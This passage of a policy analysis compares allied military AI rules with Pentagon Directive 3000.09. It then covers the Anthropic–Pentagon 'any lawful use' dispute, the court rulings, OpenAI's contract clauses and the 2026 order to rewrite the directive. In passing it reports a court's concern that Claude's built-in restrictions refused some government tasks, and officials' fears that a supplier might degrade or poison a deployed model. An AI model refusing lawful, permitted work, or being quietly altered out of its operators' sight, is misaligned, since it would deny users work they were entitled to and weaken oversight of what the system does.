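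The Australian policy therefore makes somebody accountable without requiring a second person to agree. An Accountable Officer might be able to accept the AI's risks alone, subject to the legal review and the department's ordinary purchasing rules, whereas an American programme manager cannot approve an offensive autonomous weapon. The Strategist's article proposes that Australia add points at which a person must review AI recommendations, and it cites the Pentagon's senior review as a precedent.

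Australia says its policy implements its commitments under the Political Declaration and the documents from the summits in The Hague and Seoul. This is direct evidence that a non-binding text can lead a ministry to write internal rules, or at least that a ministry finds it useful to say that it did. But the department credits its five principles to two Australian sources, the national AI ethics framework of 2019 and a 2024 policy for civilian government. The department takes its definition of AI and the label "values-based principles" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

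The wording of Australia's policy suggests that it also borrowed from Britain, NATO and the Pentagon. "Bias and Harm mitigation" is also the heading of a British principle, and Australia's "human-centric" principle, like Britain's "human-centricity", is about considering a system's impact on people. The requirement that AI perform reliably in "well-defined use cases" matches NATO's text, and "informed judgement and care" resembles a phrase that both NATO and the Pentagon use. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) likewise finds that the policy draws on those of Australia's closest allies, though the policy reads more like a statement of intent.

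The principles were probably borrowed, mostly from Britain and NATO, though the only evidence is similar wording. The link to the Political Declaration is documented. If the Pentagon influenced the principles, it probably did so through other allies' texts.

### Britain's choice of the rival standard

Britain's rules on military AI are quite different from the Pentagon's, even though the two armed forces work closely together. The UK Ministry of Defence published its principles in June 2022 and turned them into requirements in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936.

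The Pentagon decides who must approve a weapon based on the type of weapon, while Britain's Ministry of Defence goes by how much ethical risk would remain once the planned safeguards were working. An organisation within the ministry can itself approve a project with minor or moderate risk. Major risk needs approval from a body such as the committee that oversees investments. Severe or critical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

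The results can differ sharply from American ones. Software that screens job applicants could require top-level approval in Britain if it might discriminate badly, while the American directive would not cover it. An armed drone with convincing safeguards could be approved at a lower level, although the ministry gives special attention to AI that controls the use of force. Britain's system is broader and more flexible, but the level of scrutiny depends on the project's own risk assessment, so an optimistic assessment could spare a weapon from senior approval. A Pentagon team can also misclassify a weapon, but it has less room to do so because the classification depends on what the weapon does, not on how likely it is to cause harm.

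Britain also defines autonomy differently. It calls a system autonomous if it can pursue a broad goal and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Machines that only carry out pre-programmed actions are "automated". The Phalanx gun in its automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, but Britain would probably call it automated. An unarmed robot that plans its own route through a minefield could be autonomous under Britain's definition and fall outside the directive.

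British policy also rests on "meaningful human control", a phrase American diplomats have opposed for years. Britain says it achieves this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is nearly as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy does not list prohibited systems, and the ministry thinks changes to design or use could make most concepts acceptable. So Britain's stricter-sounding standard does not by itself show that it would reject a weapon the Pentagon would accept.

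The ministry describes its principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, which shows that the two sets are compatible but not that one came from the other. Both address responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability, but so do many civilian codes for AI, and the British principles lack the distinctive American wording on disengagement. They are better classed as independent convergence, because the only evidence of American influence on them is a small amount of similar wording.

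Britain has gone further than Australia in creating posts to apply its rules. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that all of them have appointed an officer. However, when the Ministry of Defence issued the requirements, it called them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

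### France's ban and its narrow definition

In April 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, proposed a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), rejects their use, manufacture and export. The committee only advises the ministry, but the government had already renounced the use of such weapons. After the opinion appeared, the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export them, according to the French technology site ActuIA.

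The Pentagon's directive contains no such ban. But the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is much narrower than the Pentagon's. It covers only weapons whose software can change its own operating rules beyond the limits first set for it and can decide on an action without a commander's assessment of the situation. Most weapons that select their own targets don't meet this definition. The committee puts them in a separate category, lethal weapons that "integrate autonomy", and would allow them under certain conditions.

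A Harpy needs senior review under the directive, but the French ban would probably not apply to it because it cannot rewrite its target list or extend its own mission. Under the French approach, a commander could assess the situation, then send it to a particular area for a limited time to attack radars from a fixed list. France is stricter than the United States about weapons that may not yet exist, but it might treat existing ones similarly.

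The committee does add firm rules for the weapons it would allow. Commanders must set each mission's objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the objective during the mission. Commanders must explicitly approve any new framework of use, however urgent the situation. One weapon may not assign another a mission that exceeds the original limits unless commanders approve. This last rule addresses a problem with swarms that the directive does not specifically mention.

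France reached these rules by its own reasoning. The committee argued that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules would break the chain of command and violate a French constitutional principle that the state must keep free control of its armed forces. It also invoked the honour and dignity of French soldiers. It called for limits in space as well as time almost two years before the Pentagon added a geographic limit to the directive. This timing counts against treating every similarity as American influence, though it does not show that the Pentagon copied France. The rules on autonomous weapons are best graded as independent convergence.

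A later opinion from the same committee, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers military AI more generally. It recommends that systems have defined use cases and be tested, verified and validated for them. The wording is close to NATO's principle on reliability, which France had endorsed, but there is no other evidence of a connection. The committee also wants France to control the data used to train its military AI while staying as interoperable with its allies as possible. These aims may conflict when an ally supplies the model.

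### How rules pass between allied militaries

In September 2020, the Pentagon created a forum for this exchange, the AI Partnership for Defense, with officials from 13 countries, including the United States. Australia, Britain, France and Japan all joined at the start. The partnership gave American officials a chance to explain their principles before any of these four countries published the texts described here. But membership shows only that officials were in contact, which is weaker evidence of American influence than Japan's appendix, and it cannot explain why Japan borrowed American test questions while France wrote its own definitions.

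Seconded officers could have a similar effect, since they work inside an ally's ministry and may help write its policies. They seldom leave a public record of their part in the drafting.

NATO's standards may eventually matter more. Its review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which the British ministry supports and expects to use in later versions of its own rules. Certification would require specific tests, whereas a principle such as "appropriate judgment and care" lets each ally decide what is appropriate. Companies that want to sell to several allies would have a reason to pass those tests. The standard could also spread British or French ideas, since the board works for all the allies.

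Joint programmes create a more immediate need for common rules. Australia, Britain and the United States are developing AI-enabled equipment for undersea vehicles under their AUKUS security partnership. They announced the project on 30 May 2026, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. If the project led to an offensive autonomous weapon for the US Navy, American officials would need enough evidence for senior review, and engineers in all three countries might have to help produce that evidence. Australia and Britain would then meet the Pentagon's requirements in one programme without adopting them as national policy.

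#### Rules built into software

An ally can also import a standard by using American software. In a 2026 article for The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, an officer describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that a partner's AI has recommended. The commander asks the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The officer argues that Australia has not chosen between the American, British and NATO wording in its published doctrine. In practice, its commanders follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool.

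The scene is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. If the software displays a confidence score and asks for one approval, a commander with little time will probably work that way, whatever Australian policy requires. Australian forces would then be following the American standard before Australia had adopted it in its own procedures. Australian law still applies, and the article proposes that legal officers ask whether Australia's own rules of engagement authorise the strike.

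Japan faces similar pressure to keep up with American forces. After its Defense Ministry studied the use of AI in the war with Iran, a ministry official warned that cooperation would be difficult if Japan's forces fell behind, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). This pressure is to adopt the technology, and only indirectly the rules.

#### The clause on foreign sales

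The directive's export clause does very little to spread its rules. The Department of Defense requires sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through its existing checks on technology security and disclosure to foreign governments. The Under Secretary for Policy approves the department's position on each sale. The clause doesn't require the buyer to set up a senior review, train its operators to American standards or accept the directive's definition of human judgment. Washington could attach such conditions to a particular contract, but the directive doesn't require it to.

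A buyer may still get some of the directive's effects through the weapon itself. If American engineers designed a missile to break off its attack outside a set area, the export version may do the same. But the buyer would have no rule of its own requiring this, so the next weapon it bought elsewhere could lack the feature.

Britain's policy puts more pressure on foreign suppliers. Before the ministry uses AI from abroad, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and somebody must provide a statement of ethical assurance. An American company that wants British contracts therefore has a reason to keep the evidence British officials ask for. The rule is weaker for AI that Britain exports or shares with partners. The officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the recipient would use it in line with British policy.

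### What China and Russia say

China and Russia are outside these alliance channels, but both accept some of the same terms. Russia has accepted the term "human control" provided that each state can choose how to exercise that control.

China gave a more detailed description of fully autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, listing five features: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to act in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China called weapons with these features unacceptable but accepted other autonomous weapons that remain under human control. Few if any existing weapons have all five features, so banning only such weapons would not change most militaries' plans.

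The last feature in China's definition is similar to the French committee's definition, which also requires that a weapon be able to develop beyond the limits people set for it. A shared interest in rejecting an extreme kind of weapon while keeping more useful ones explains the resemblance more easily than contact does, although China published its version three years earlier and French diplomats sat in the same expert group. Shared interests could also explain much of the similarity between Britain's principles and the Pentagon's.

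## How military rules reach AI companies through contracts

Directive 3000.09 binds only Pentagon staff, but they cannot approve a weapon without evidence from the company that makes it. Suppose a company is building a drone that selects its own targets. To meet the directive's rules on testing and on limiting attacks in time and area, the office buying the drone has to ask for test data and a way to stop an attack. The company's engineers then have to supply the data and design the drone so that its attacks can be stopped.

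The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, published responsible AI guidelines in November 2021. The guidelines turn the Pentagon's five ethical principles into questions for project teams, including the companies it buys from, to answer as they plan, develop and deploy a system. Early questions include who might use the system and whom it could harm.

Companies that sell frontier AI have also adapted to this customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its changes in statements to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. It built separate models for national security users, called Claude Gov, which have looser usage rules that allow, for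 example, offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operations.

These changes met the Pentagon's needs and its rules on security and purchasing, which are separate from the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), there was no public sign as of April 2026 that the Pentagon used any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Contracts can clearly change what an AI company builds, but it is less clear that the directive has done so.

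### The order to accept "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the restrictions had raised no recorded security concerns.

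That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers generative AI to the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is addressed to the Pentagon's senior leaders, military commanders and agency directors. Like the directive, it is an internal document and contains no orders to companies. But in it, Hegseth instructed staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. By February, law firms such as Holland & Knight were explaining the consequences to contractors (*Department of War's Artificial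 Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026).

#### What each side wanted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but objected that current frontier models were too unreliable to power them. He also thought that AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. For example, software could build detailed profiles of millions of people from location records and social media posts that the government may lawfully collect. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found limits on these uses unacceptable.

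The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to conduct. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to do that. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials could still reasonably worry that it would object to a later one.

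On autonomous weapons, the two positions were closer than the public quarrel suggested. If frontier models are as unreliable as Amodei says, the directive's tests should keep them out of these weapons anyway. Anthropic's ban would matter only if officials approved a weapon the company considered unsafe or skipped the checks. Officials can skip some checks by using the directive's waiver for urgent cases. The January strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The directive is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

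The surveillance dispute was harder to settle by testing, because a model could work perfectly and still help the government watch people in ways Anthropic considered wrong. Anthropic was asking for a limit that Congress had not imposed, which gives the Pentagon's argument about elected government more weight here.

#### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies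 that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to make the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

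Through procurement, the Pentagon spread a ban on Anthropic's products across a large industry within weeks. It issued the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later its chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove the products and told them to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model even for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

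The supply chain risk designation had a narrower legal reach than Hegseth had announced. Anthropic said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later took a similar position, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They said contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and the designation would not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

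### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. It filed in both because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California heard the other challenge, along with the case against the President's order and Hegseth's announcement.

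| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
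| Procedure | The government should have heard Anthropic first | The Pentagon gave prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. One refers to an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance, while the other refers to a person, which includes a company. Both statutes concern sabotage and similar interference, so the courts also had to decide whether Anthropic might plausibly interfere with the Pentagon's use of Claude.

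Lin found no good evidence that it would. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that officials had acted to punish Anthropic for its public stance.

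In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had ample reason for concern. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Lin gave less weight to similar facts. In a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped resolve the problem.

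The majority's concern is reasonable for a buyer, because software that might refuse a lawful order is a poor tool for an army. It is a less convincing reason to single out Anthropic. At the May hearing, two of the judges described the model as "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but those descriptions fit every frontier model. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and later dissented.

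Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and her ruling addressed the penalties that went beyond that choice. Her earlier injunction stayed in force when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a separate designation. Her August order says the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly reported in April that the D.C. Circuit's decision had undone the injunction.

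On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act.

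The uncertainty affects other suppliers too. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors will find it harder to know what counts as a supply chain risk. A company that wants to limit military use of its models must now consider that it could lose subcontracting work as well as the contract itself.

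### How OpenAI's contract uses the directive

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", as the January order required.

Two sentences in the contract deal with autonomous weapons. The first bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The second cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The Pentagon wrote those testing rules for officials, and three years later they appeared in a commercial contract. None of the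 allied policies described earlier offers such direct evidence of borrowing from the directive.

#### What the date fixes

The date matters because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. In contracts, a dated reference to a document usually means that version only, while an undated reference may include later versions. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep meeting the current standards even if it changed its own rules.

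OpenAI's reading is plausible for testing. The contract names the version of the directive and also spells out the duty to test, so that duty would probably survive if the Pentagon weakened or even cancelled the directive. The Pentagon can't rewrite a signed contract by revising an internal policy. But the testing standard is loose, because neither the directive nor the published clauses set a maximum failure rate.

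The reading is much weaker for the sentence on human control, which refers to "Department policy" without a number or date. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force when someone uses the model. A revised directive could then narrow the prohibition without OpenAI's consent, or widen it if the new text required an operator to approve each target. Neither company has released its full contract (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*), so another clause might settle the question.

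A revision would probably change OpenAI's own duties very little under either reading, because both sentences limit what the Pentagon does with the models and neither specifies what OpenAI must build. If a new directive required more evidence from testing, the Pentagon would have to ask OpenAI for it, and the two would negotiate over who did the work. The published clauses also leave out most of the directive. They do not mention senior review, limits on time and area, or "appropriate levels of human judgment", unless a general reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols" includes them.

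#### What "requires human control" prohibits

The directive requires human judgment but not a human in the loop, so a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy could pass senior review and enter service. If no other rule required human control of that drone, OpenAI's clause would not stop the Pentagon from letting one of the company's models direct it.

The clause does prohibit some uses, such as those covered by the separate human-in-the-loop policy for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would probably also breach the contract if it let an OpenAI model choose targets for a semi-autonomous weapon without a new approval. A similar case is defensive guns that skip senior review because a person supervises them. But the Pentagon's own policy already forbids all of these uses.

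OpenAI's public descriptions of its position are broader than the clause. One of its stated red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception for weapons that policy allows. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". This wording is closer to the directive, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. Readers who saw only the red line could easily think the contract was stricter than it is.

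#### Keeping the models in the cloud

Besides this clause, OpenAI relies on running its models in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as drones, which it says makes fully autonomous weapons impossible under this contract. The argument works well for the weapons that most need autonomy, because a drone whose link to headquarters has been jammed can't use a model in a data centre.

It works less well when the drone stays connected. A cloud model could send instructions to the drone, unless OpenAI's other safeguards blocked it. The model could also do much of the work that leads to an attack. Glover recounts that an unnamed source told The Verge that large algorithms in the cloud already handle much of the identification, tracking and analysis of targets. Since the directive most likely does not cover headquarters software that only ranks targets, the contract's sentence on testing might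 not cover it either.

### Does citing existing policy add a constraint?

Critics of the deal object that a promise to follow existing law and policy adds nothing, because the Pentagon must already follow both and can change the policy. An account from a source familiar with the agreement partly supports them. The source told Axios that the restrictions reflected existing law and policy and were not meant to create new legal standards. OpenAI's clause allows whatever the Pentagon's rules allow, while Anthropic's ban would have applied even to lawful autonomous weapons.

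Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but required the Pentagon to define the relevant laws in the contract, which would protect the company if those laws changed. She added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses, and that OpenAI had kept control over its models and safeguards.

Her first point holds for the dated testing rule but much less for the undated clause on human control. Contracts also have a benefit she does not mention in the remarks Glover quotes. Once a rule from an internal directive is in a contract, the supplier has a legal interest in whether the Pentagon obeys it and can act on a violation from outside the chain of command, even though the content of the rule may be the same. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement after a breach.

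Her second point also has some force, as a comparison with Anthropic's arrangement shows.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban only where law, regulation or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data |
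| Company's view of military use | Cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | Runs the models itself, with cleared staff involved |
| Technical control after deployment | Cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Can update the classifiers, smaller models that check for prohibited uses |

Anthropic's contract had stronger wording than the one OpenAI accepted, but Anthropic had little ability to discover or stop a violation. OpenAI kept more technical control, and might prevent some uses that its contract allows if its classifiers and staff work as it describes. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, and a company may hesitate to block its largest military customer after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

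The comparison also makes the Pentagon's position harder to understand. It excluded Anthropic partly over fears that the company might interfere with Claude, yet OpenAI has far more power over models already in use. According to Mulligan, the Pentagon did not mind if a model refused requests, but objected to suppliers that tried to "govern our operational decisions through usage policies". This position is coherent, but it fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's reliance on restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude.

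Public pressure improved the terms on surveillance. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose sharply after the announcement, and Altman admitted that the rollout had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on surveillance through purchased data and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. The published amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned on 7 March and said that surveillance and autonomous weapons had both deserved more deliberation.

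### When company limits compete with the state's rule

When Altman announced the deal, he said of OpenAI's principles that the Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement". The state's rule so became part of the company's promise to the public. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would put the reference to the directive into more contracts.

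Anthropic's limits worked in the opposite direction. For about two years, the Pentagon accepted the company's usage policy, which was stricter on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's own directive. If the best model came with a ban, officials had to obey it or use something else, though Anthropic could not impose the ban on other suppliers or force the military to keep buying Claude. The January order was meant to end competition between suppliers with different limits by requiring every AI supplier to accept the same clause.

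Google and xAI seem to have offered less resistance. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon planned to put xAI's Grok model on classified and unclassified networks. Under the January order, new contracts with either company should contain the "any lawful use" provision. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns also suggests that they accepted the provision more readily.

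OpenAI says several other frontier companies generally share its red lines, but that some have reduced or removed their safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies. Such a policy may offer very little protection once the customer has the right to any lawful use. Employees do not always agree with their companies' positions. Some at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed court briefs supporting Anthropic.

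These rules spread more through coercion than persuasion. The Pentagon could offer large contracts and threaten exclusion, and its agreement with OpenAI showed that it had an alternative to Anthropic. Its demand went from an internal memorandum to a signed contract with a leading AI company in seven weeks, whereas diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Contracts are fast partly because few people have to agree to them. But they expire, and other governments can copy only the clauses that a company or ministry publishes.

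The dispute may yet affect the state's own rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. It would also require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, links that spring's wave of proposals to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, and describes the text's path through Congress as uncertain. If Congress enacted those requirements, "any lawful use" in OpenAI's contract would allow less than it did when the company signed, because the law would be stricter.

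## What happens when the country that wrote the rule changes it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). OpenAI's contract cites the existing version. Allies and companies took their rules from that version or from other Pentagon documents of the same period. What they do with those rules after the update should help show whether they accepted a norm or were only following the United States.

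### What the June memorandum ordered

One sentence of the memorandum orders the Pentagon to update the directive and then review it every year as AI capabilities change. The update should ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and in a way that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test their AI and make sure it is reliable and controllable. Trump did not specify which of the directive's rules should change. The memorandum mentions neither senior review nor "appropriate levels of human judgment".

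Readers had little information and came to opposite conclusions. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's passages on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* gives more weight to the memorandum's restraints, such as protections against releasing models with undetected flaws. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned contractors in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum might radically change the American approach.

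According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The change is smaller than it sounds, because every Pentagon directive already gets a routine annual check, though that check doesn't focus on what AI can do. A text that may change every year is also harder for other countries to copy. Japan's ministry could spend a year adapting one version and then find that Washington had replaced it.

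The memorandum also cancels National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's order on the same subject, and its associated guidance. Officials had 90 days to produce both a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. Because the annex is classified, foreign ministries could copy a rule moved into it only if American officials chose to share it.

#### The duty to end contracts

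As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The duty extends to subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report each exception to two of the president's assistants.

One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It reflects fears officials had raised about Anthropic, but it could also affect OpenAI, which can update the classifiers on its models. If an update blocked a task that officers relied on, the Pentagon might regard it as degrading the system. OpenAI could presumably get approval first, but that would give the Pentagon a say over the company's safeguards. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the memorandum's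 general policies into contract requirements. Companies may therefore lose some of their own limits on military use before the Pentagon changes the directive.

### The September deadline

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, the day before the UN expert group adopted its final report in Geneva. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December. A published one would have been hard to miss, since DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) appeared the day the last version took effect. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known version. The public record does not show whether a replacement already exists or what it would contain.

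The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. Lateness seems more likely, because programme managers and contractors would struggle to follow a directive that few of them could see. Congress may know which it is, because the Pentagon has to brief the defence committees on any change.

Meanwhile, the department has been reorganising how it buys and uses drones. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. An internal memo of 30 November set dates for building it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command should reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027, and its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned forces. The reported milestones include guidance to the armed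 forces and the choice of a commander, but not a new directive, although the rules for autonomous weapons are officially due for replacement.

### Arguments over the rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also argued that a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed civilians there, and that an adversary could tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and how regularly it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

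He had received no reply by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". This repeats the old misreading, and it came from the department that was rewriting the directive. The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon. But someone who took the statement literally would expect the new directive to keep a requirement that the current one doesn't contain.

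The administration argues that delay is also dangerous. In the memorandum, Trump blamed his predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth had gone further in his January strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

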